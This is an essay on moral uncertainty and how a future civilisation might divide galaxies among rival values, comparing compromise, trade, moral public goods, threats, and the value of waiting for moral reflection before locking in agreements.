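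Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents this as a trade between a majority with ordinary moral views, who think a common-sense utopia achieves most of what is possible, and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The majority take the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies. Each group gets a future that is nearly as good as possible by its own standards, even if one group is much smaller.

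One could object to the word "nearly". The utilitarians give up only one 20-billionth of the total, but that is a galaxy of flourishing lives, which on a linear view matter as much as any others. Still, the utilitarians would almost certainly lose more than a galaxy by fighting over the Milky Way.

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) gives a small model of a similar arrangement. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values concern the places and people near us and don't call for ever larger quantities, while exotic values apply equally to all places and times. Nardo imagines space divided into shells around the Earth, with the innermost shell preserving a kinder version of ordinary life and the outer shells used for steadily stranger aims.

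In the model, nearby resources matter 100 times as much as distant ones on mundane values, and the reverse holds on exotic values. If exotic values get a fraction *x* of the nearby resources and *y* of the distant ones, the totals are:

- mundane values: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic values: *x* + 100*y*

| Division | Total on mundane values | Total on exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50.5 | 50.5 |
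| 60% of everything to mundane values, 40% to exotic | 60.6 | 40.4 |
| Nearby resources to mundane values, distant to exotic | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

Nardo points out that, if the two sides bargain from an even split, the Nash solution is to give each side the resources it prefers. This is the same specialisation that kept A's and B's owners from sharing the farm and the car. It also makes credences nearly irrelevant, because giving each side its preferred resources beats a proportional split on both sets of values for any credence in mundane values between about 1% and 99%. MEC recommends the same division over that range if the agent takes the model's units at face value. MFT would instead give everything to exotic values if the agent had 51% credence in them.

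The gains in the model come entirely from the two sides preferring different resources. Neither side is assumed to be satiable, since each total rises in a straight line. Satiability is a separate reason to expect a good deal, and in reality people with ordinary values may both be satiable and prefer different resources. If they were insatiable and also wanted distant galaxies, the deal would fail.

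### How likely is such a division?

Nardo thinks a stratified utopia has only about a 5% chance of happening. The estimate multiplies four rough probabilities:

- 75% that resources go to the values on which they matter most
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens
- 45% that they still call for different resources by then
- 30% that the arrangement lasts

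Any of these could fail in several ways. One set of values might win. People might tell AI systems to make them as much money as possible, and the systems might compete for distant stars on behalf of people who never cared about those stars. People who want to be richer than their neighbours cannot all be satisfied, though Nardo suggests they would compete over expensive nearby property more than cheap distant galaxies.

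Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that great wealth makes people generous once they have met their own needs. Some people might want endless copies of themselves, or galaxies as collector's items. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a 5% return on billionaires' total wealth of about $16 trillion would be $800 billion a year, while billionaires give away about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence about a much richer future, but it suggests that fewer people are satiable than one might hope.

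A commenter on Nardo's essay complained that Nardo had started from an attractive idea and looked for arguments to support it. The commenter expected a war over values to end with one side taking everything, and thought the proposed utopia would lose more than 90% of the value in the universe. Nardo accepted the first criticism and put the probability at 5–10%.

Even if the division were likely, it might not be fair. Nardo finds something troubling about one set of values getting 99% of the stars, though the number of stars may be a poor measure of what each side receives. People might also come to want distant resources after reflecting on their ordinary values. In that case, they would have traded away almost everything because of a preference they no longer had.

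### What remains for rival linear views

These compromises leave nearly all the galaxies unallocated. Suppose a civilisation has a credence of 0.5 in a satiable view, 0.3 in one linear view and 0.2 in another. It can set aside the Milky Way for the satiable view and have more than 19.99 billion galaxies left. Its credences in the linear views are in the ratio 60 to 40, so it faces the 60/40 case again, with galaxies as the units. Splitting the galaxies lowers expected choiceworthiness, as before, and backing one view risks losing almost everything.

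Trade helps much less here. Forethought suggests that people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create beings that have both. But if the best arrangement of matter on each view is very specific, no mixture will be close to the best on both. Even a perfect mixture would give each of two equal parties only twice what it would get from half the galaxies. A hundredfold gain would require an arrangement that is close to ideal on at least a hundred different views.

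Similar views may be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship. Each could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other.

Supporters of a true linear view might also start with few resources. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people make up about one in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences. The rest would compete for the same galaxies for selfish or ideological reasons.

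### Goods that nobody would fund alone

A split can also waste resources when everyone shares a goal but nobody values it enough to fund it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

In its thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, so if they choose separately, they all choose simulations. If they all choose consensium instead, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which she values as much as 1,000 galaxies of her own simulations.

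The same arithmetic applies when an agent splits her resources equally among several moral theories that place no value on one another's favourite uses. With two theories, spending everything on a shared use is better on both if, on each theory, it is more than half as good as that theory's favourite. With 100 theories, it only has to be more than 1% as good. The more theories she splits her resources among, the more likely it is that some compromise would have been better on all of them.

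Imaginary owners can agree to the compromise, but real people have a reason to let others pay for it. Forethought compares three arrangements to show how much this matters. Each has $100 trillion available, and people care strongly about their basic needs up to a point, less about simulations and very slightly about consensium. The multi-person cases have 10 billion people.

| Arrangement | Basic needs | Simulations | Consensium |
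|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations is worth 0.025 to the person who spends it, and a dollar spent on consensium is worth 0.000000000005. But if everyone matches her dollar for consensium, together they spend $10 billion on it, which is worth 0.05 to her.

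Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can achieve this coordination. If a contract requires everyone to sign, a single refusal makes it fail. If it requires 90% to sign, each person may hope that enough others will sign without her. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people. This is quite different from giving each person or worldview its own region to run as it likes.

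People who each split their own resources between moral views would respond differently. Forethought models someone with two parts, one that cares only about her private good and another that cares only about the shared one. If the parts have equal weight and bargain, she spends half her resources on each good. A million such people would devote half their galaxies to consensium without any agreement between them, far more than in the uncoordinated case above. But they would still devote only half even if coordination made consensium a million times cheaper, so they would miss the other half of the gain.

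The value of coordination also depends on the shared goal. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space empty. They might also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to her own nation 100 times as much as consensium. By her own values, she does ten times better by coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists than with all 10 billion people.

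### Harmful uses and threats

The Milky Way compromise assumes that people with ordinary values don't much mind what happens in other galaxies, but some will. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on certain environmentalist and suffering-focused views, widespread settlement of space would be a catastrophe whoever did it. Control of a small region wouldn't satisfy people with those views.

The commenter on Nardo's essay made the same objection using the example of two people. One thinks the natural world is full of horrific suffering, and the other thinks living in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture. If each regards the other's ideal as worse than nothing, dividing the universe gives each of them a region they love and another they wish didn't exist. Nardo replied that people who think nature is terrible usually care about the scale of suffering, so they would care much more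 about distant galaxies than about Earth.

Nardo thinks conflicts over sacred places are more common. Some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Both groups may be satiable, in that they need very little, but they need incompatible uses of the same site.

Threats can spoil a division of resources even when nobody's preferred use of their share harms anyone else. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, by creating whatever their targets think worst. If good and bad count equally, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that this lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points. If bad counts 100 times as much as good, the 1% outweighs everything achieved with the other 99%. They think even small risks of this kind could remove much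 of the expected value of a future in which many groups bargain.

Concentrating power to avoid threats also has a serious drawback. The fewer people in control, the less likely that any of them holds the correct view, and its supporters may have nobody left to trade with.

### When value depends on the whole

Dividing the universe into regions works best when the value of each region doesn't depend on the others. Linear views have this feature at large scales, but many other views don't.

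Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that did badly on one factor would then be poor, however well it did on the rest. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03.

On such a view, giving each factor its own region could be a serious mistake. Suppose value is the share of people who are happy multiplied by the share who are free. If half the universe is happy but not free and the other half is free but not happy, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A universe where 90% of people are happy and 90% are free scores 0.81. Splitting resources between a theory of happiness and a theory of freedom is a reasonable response to doubt about which one is true, but it is a poor choice if value depends on happiness and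 freedom together.

Concern for the whole can also favour a division. If diversity matters in itself, a universe with many kinds of society may be better than one with the best kind everywhere. Equality tends to count against a division. Nardo's proposal would block information coming from the outer shells so that ordinary life kept its meaning. People in the inner shells would lead worse lives than those further out, without knowing it. This seems unjust to Nardo, who suggests moving people to an outer shell when they die if they would endorse the move on reflection. Someone who thinks large inequalities are bad in themselves would still object to the inequality before the move.

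Views can also conflict over who should shape the future as a whole. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other beings in charge. He thinks the two groups might be able to trade. But someone who wants humanity to guide the future could reasonably see a compromise that keeps only the Milky Way human as a defeat.

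## Should the future be divided now or after more moral reflection?

A civilisation that divides its galaxies now has to rely on its current credences in moral theories, which a few centuries of moral philosophy might change. If it waits, it may learn which theory is true, but it may also lose the chance to decide how the galaxies are divided.

### What is an answer worth?

Lloyd works out how much an agent should pay for moral knowledge in a case with an infallible oracle. The agent has equal credence in theories T1 and T2, and will soon have 100 units to spend on X, Y or Z. On T1, a unit is worth 10 if she spends it on X, 9 on Y and −10 on Z. On T2, the values of X and Z are swapped. Before she spends anything, she can pay the oracle to tell her which theory is true. On both theories, a fee of *w* is as bad as losing *w* units of value.

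Without the oracle, the best choice under MEC is to spend everything on Y, which is worth 900 on either theory. If she pays the oracle's fee, *w*, she can spend the rest on the best use according to the true theory and get 1,000 − *w*. She should therefore pay any fee below 100.

Lloyd's own theory gives the same price through different reasoning. Without the oracle, the theories' imaginary owners would agree to buy Y and get 900 each. Each is certain that her theory is true, so she expects the oracle to endorse it and give her control of all 100 units. Both therefore want to consult the oracle at any fee below 100, although one of them will be disappointed.

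The two approaches diverge if the oracle can make mistakes, as any realistic source of moral advice can. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. If it endorses T1, the agent's credence in T1 rises to 0.9. Spending everything on X then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800. This is less than the 900 she would get from Y, so under MEC she should still buy Y. The advice is worth nothing to her unless the oracle is right more than 95% of the time.

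Under Lloyd's theory, the same advice leaves both owners worse off on average. The owner of T1 now controls 90 units and can demand a better deal. Under the bargaining rule, the agent spends about 42 units on X and 58 on Y, which is worth about 942 on T1 and 100 on T2. Before the oracle answers, each owner expects a 90% chance of 942 and a 10% chance of 100, or 858 on average. Both would prefer the 900 they get without the oracle, so the agent should refuse to listen even if the advice is free. That seems a serious drawback for a theory meant to guide people who are still learning about ethics.

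Learning which moral theory is true is worth more when no good compromise exists. In the 60/40 case, backing A has an expected value of 340, and an infallible oracle would raise it to 500. Under MEC, the agent should give up as much as 160 to consult the oracle, or 32% of the maximum, compared with 10% in Lloyd's case. Similarly, if some people want only the Milky Way, a civilisation can give it to them without finding out whether their values are correct. It has much more to gain from learning which of two rival linear views is true.

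### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a civilisation faces the version of the 60/40 case in which neither theory values the other's use of resources. Backing A now yields an expected 0.60 of the most value attainable on the true theory, while a proportional split yields 0.52.

If the civilisation waits, let *q* be the chance that it loses the opportunity altogether, and *r* the chance that it otherwise ends up acting on the true theory. Waiting is then worth

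(1 − *q*)*r*

With *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9, this is 0.81. On these figures, the timing of the decision matters more than the rule. Even if the civilisation waited and then split its resources 90/10, it would expect 0.9 × (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.74, still better than backing A today.

The result is sensitive to how good the reflection is:

| Chance of acting on the true theory after waiting (*r*) | Largest risk of losing the opportunity (*q*) worth taking |
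|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

*r* is easy to overestimate because people must both discover the true theory and follow it. If they have a 0.9 chance of discovering it and a 0.7 chance of then following it, *r* is only 0.63. If *q* is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.57, slightly less than backing A immediately.

### The long reflection and viatopia

*What is existential security* quotes the three-phase strategy for humanity that Ord proposes in one of his books. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes a "long reflection" on what to value, and only afterwards tries to achieve its potential. In the model, the first phase lowers *q* before the second tries to raise *r*. That order makes sense because reflection in a dangerous world might end before it produces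 any answers.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls "viatopia". A viatopian society doesn't yet know what the best future would be, but it is well placed to reach something close to it. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A viatopia might have very low catastrophic risk, material abundance, the ability to gain from trade, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that it would last a long time, because superintelligent AI could do a huge amount of thinking in a few years.

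His formal definition is less demanding than the informal one, since it counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In the simple model, a civilisation that immediately locked in theory A would qualify, because its expected value is 0.60. The case for keeping options open therefore has to rest on the claim that nobody should be anywhere near 60% confident in a theory precise enough to determine how to use a galaxy. That claim seems right to anyone who takes moral disagreement seriously, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

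Wei Dai, who has written about moral uncertainty for many years, commented on MacAskill's essay that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may not help enough. In his view, solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's essay partly answers Mathers with the point that lost travellers can know to climb to higher ground before they know where to go. It offers much less against Wei Dai's objection, which is about whether *r* would rise at all.

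### How fast is the opportunity shrinking?

The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that the relative loss is "about one part in five billion" a year.

A rough calculation supports this figure. A spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach places up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the reachable volume falls by 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion.

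Three galaxies are an enormous loss in absolute terms, but reflecting for 10,000 years would forfeit only about one part in 500,000 of what is reachable. If that reflection raised the chance of acting on the true theory by even a thousandth of a percentage point, the gain would outweigh the loss.

Even a one-in-a-million annual chance of losing everything reduces the future's expected value about 5,000 times as much as cosmic expansion does. If the annual chance is 0.1% and *r* is 0.9, waiting remains better than backing A for about 400 years. At 1% a year, it remains better for only about 40. So the main reason to hurry is the risk of catastrophe or a seizure of power, and a civilisation that can reduce those risks has a very long time to think.

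Humanity might be able to start settling space while it is still reflecting on morality. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the reachable galaxies beyond it. The spacecraft could build an industrial base and a radio telescope array, then wait for instructions. Deciding who may send those instructions would still be difficult, and rivals might have no way to check what the spacecraft would do. Messages sent too late would never reach the most distant spacecraft, so those would need default orders from the start.

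### Power may not wait

If a civilisation puts off deciding how to divide the future, it may lose the chance to decide. Forethought describes how a ruling group could reach "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. It could train AI systems to enforce its constitution and keep the original versions to check that later ones hadn't drifted. If rulers also stopped ageing, or designed their successors' preferences, the usual ways regimes change would disappear.

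On this account, *q* could grow a lot without any visible catastrophe. People might believe they were still in a long reflection even after one group had settled the outcome.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, accepts that events this century could have very persistent effects but finds no evidence that they would predictably change the expected value of the future. Narrowing the range of possible futures might leave their average value unchanged. If that is right, it favours waiting, because a seizure of power would no longer be worth zero. If whoever took control had an even chance of acting on the true theory, waiting would be worth 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. But an even chance is probably too generous. Forethought thinks would-be dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator would face little pressure to listen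 to opposing arguments.

### Reflection may not converge

Moral disagreement might grow as people get more time and information, although many hope it would fade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and go 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. People may now agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal, and partly because nobody has reflected very much.

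Forethought expects moral reflection to run into problems whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them alien, and people may avoid learning them or learn them without wanting to act on them. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same view. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no human has ever had.

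If there are no objective moral truths, *r* also means something different for each person. For someone who wants the future to follow the values she would endorse on reflection, *r* is the chance that the eventual decision-makers will share those values. Everyone could reasonably think their own *r* is low. In that case, they would still have to divide the galaxies after reflecting, and they would know exactly how much they disagree.

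An early bargain might also take fewer resources, because a modest increase would give many people today most of what they want. Forethought points out that once people are very rich, their remaining desires may grow in proportion to resources and be much harder to satisfy. But an early bargain could therefore fix people's shares according to desires they are about to outgrow.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

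Some deals are possible only while the parties don't know who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each think they have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep one. If each country values resources logarithmically, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. A treaty could instead guarantee each country 5,000 units, 50 times as much.

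The gains shrink as one side pulls ahead. The table applies the same assumptions to other odds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The leader will accept an even split only while its chance of winning is below about 92%. Above that, it will insist on more, and once it is certain of winning, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

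These gains come from aversion to risk. A power that valued resources linearly would value an even gamble at about 5,000 units, so an equal split would be no better for it unless fighting wasted resources. The argument is therefore weakest for the linear views that would use nearly all the galaxies. It is stronger for actual governments, since few leaders would willingly accept an even chance of their country's destruction.

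Making such a treaty last is harder than agreeing to it. Once one side knows it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break the agreement, and sanctions afterwards wouldn't matter. Forethought suggests that both sides could grow at the same pace, so that no single violation would be decisive, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. Forethought is cautiously hopeful about these mechanisms, but nobody has tested them.

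People could also bet on ethics itself. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava is strongly motivated to do good if there are objective facts about how to do it, while Ben's moral motivation doesn't depend on this. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI system they both trust concludes that such facts exist, and that she will pay him if it concludes they don't. Ava would then have more money when she cares most about using it. Such a bet lets reflection affect who controls resources, but Ava and Ben must make it before the answer is known.

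### Do old deals still bind?

Suppose T1's owner gives up some resources now in exchange for part of T2's share later, and the agent then moves most of her credence from T1 to a third theory. If the deal still holds, some of her later spending will follow a theory she has largely abandoned. Lloyd thinks that would be wrong, so he would replace the deal with the one the owners would have made if the agent had always had her present credences, just as he would revise a deal after new evidence. T1's owner would then lose most of what she was due under the original deal.

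An example from Wei Dai shows why this matters. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an impatient egoist. They think the universe is equally likely to support an unimaginably large amount of computation or only about 10¹²⁰ operations. Tom promises Eve his whole $1 million fortune if the universe turns out to be the smaller kind, and she promises him $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Tom is happy with this trade because far more would be at stake in the larger universe.

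Wei Dai noticed that theories inside one person's moral parliament could make the same trade. Theories that put great weight on vast futures would give up their votes if the universe turned out to be small, in exchange for more votes if it turned out to be large. Our universe now seems to be the smaller kind, so a person who had held such a parliament would be left with theories that put little weight on the far future, but Wei Dai found that he still cared about it.

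For example, an agent has 100 units of resources and equal credence in two theories, V and N. V gives special weight to vast futures, and N doesn't. On V, a unit is worth a million in a large universe and 1 in a small one. On N, it is worth 1 in either. Suppose each theory gets 50 units, and the owner of V's share gives up all 50 in the small universe for 25 of N's in the large one.

| | V's units in large / small universe | Expected value on V | Expected value on N |
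|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 / 50 | About 25 million | 50 |
| Trade | 75 / 0 | About 37.5 million | 62.5 |

The trade is better on both theories. But if the universe turns out to be small, V gets nothing, even though the agent still has 0.5 credence in V.

Lloyd's rule would give V its 50 units back, since its owner would never have agreed to the trade if she had known the universe was small. Likewise, the rule returns N's 25 units if the universe is large. V therefore ends up with 50 units in both cases, as if nobody had traded, and both theories rate this outcome as worse in expectation than trading. To keep the gains from trade, an agent has to honor some earlier deals that she now dislikes.

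She could have the owners agree in advance on a policy for every discovery and change of credence she thinks possible. That would be efficient by her original credences, but far too complicated for a real person, and she would still find some force in Wei Dai's objection whenever a theory she believed had lost its bet. Under MEC with a fixed exchange rate, she wouldn't need deals. If she learned that the universe was small, she would give V less weight in her spending because less would be at stake under V.

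Promises between real people are different: if Tom becomes an egoist before he has to pay Eve, he still owes her the money. Two groups that divide the galaxies would be making this kind of promise, so a later change in the balance of moral opinion wouldn't automatically release either of them. Forethought does distinguish between regretting how a bet turned out and realising that it was foolish to make it. Courts already release people from some contracts they made under duress or by mistake, and a civilisation might reasonably go further for contracts involving galaxies. But if it goes too far, nobody will be able to rely on an agreement, because later generations might reinterpret it.

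### Guaranteed minimums and a reserve

*Carving up the future* warns against dividing space too soon, using the example of Spain and Portugal, which negotiated a treaty dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first Atlantic voyage in March 1493. They did so without maps and without agreeing that he had found a new continent. But the paper argues that people could already agree on a minimum set of protections. Few people, for instance, want immortal sadistic dictators or want anyone to be forced to live forever.

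A civilisation could treat resources the same way by guaranteeing each serious view a minimum share and holding back the rest. Suppose it guarantees 10% each to A and B and keeps 80% in reserve. If the guarantees would survive a seizure of the reserve, the plan is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.75. That is less than the 0.81 from reserving everything, but if someone seizes the reserve, the true theory still gets 10% instead of nothing. The guarantees don't help against extinction, so they make the most sense when the main danger is one group taking over.

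Guarantees for satiable views require far fewer resources. Setting aside the Milky Way for people with ordinary values takes one galaxy, fewer than cosmic expansion puts out of reach each year. There is little reason to delay such a guarantee, as long as those people can still change their minds. The case for a large reserve is strongest for rival linear views, because every extra percentage point given to one leaves less for the others, and a better answer would be worth the most there.

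Early agreements could also have an end date. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States, and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. But the parties may spend the interim competing for a stronger position. If one is far ahead when they renegotiate, the others lose much of what they gained by agreeing early.

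Another safeguard would be to limit how much anyone can sign away. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold them for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects on similar grounds to a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and today's distribution of wealth becomes permanent. Forethought suggests people might be allowed to stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This would preserve some of the gains from early deals while letting each person decide what to do with most of her share later, when she is wiser.

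Somebody also has to protect the reserve. New treaties could make all claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, so nobody would own those resources while people were still deliberating. But a power strong enough to enforce such a treaty against everyone else might be strong enough to take the reserve for itself.
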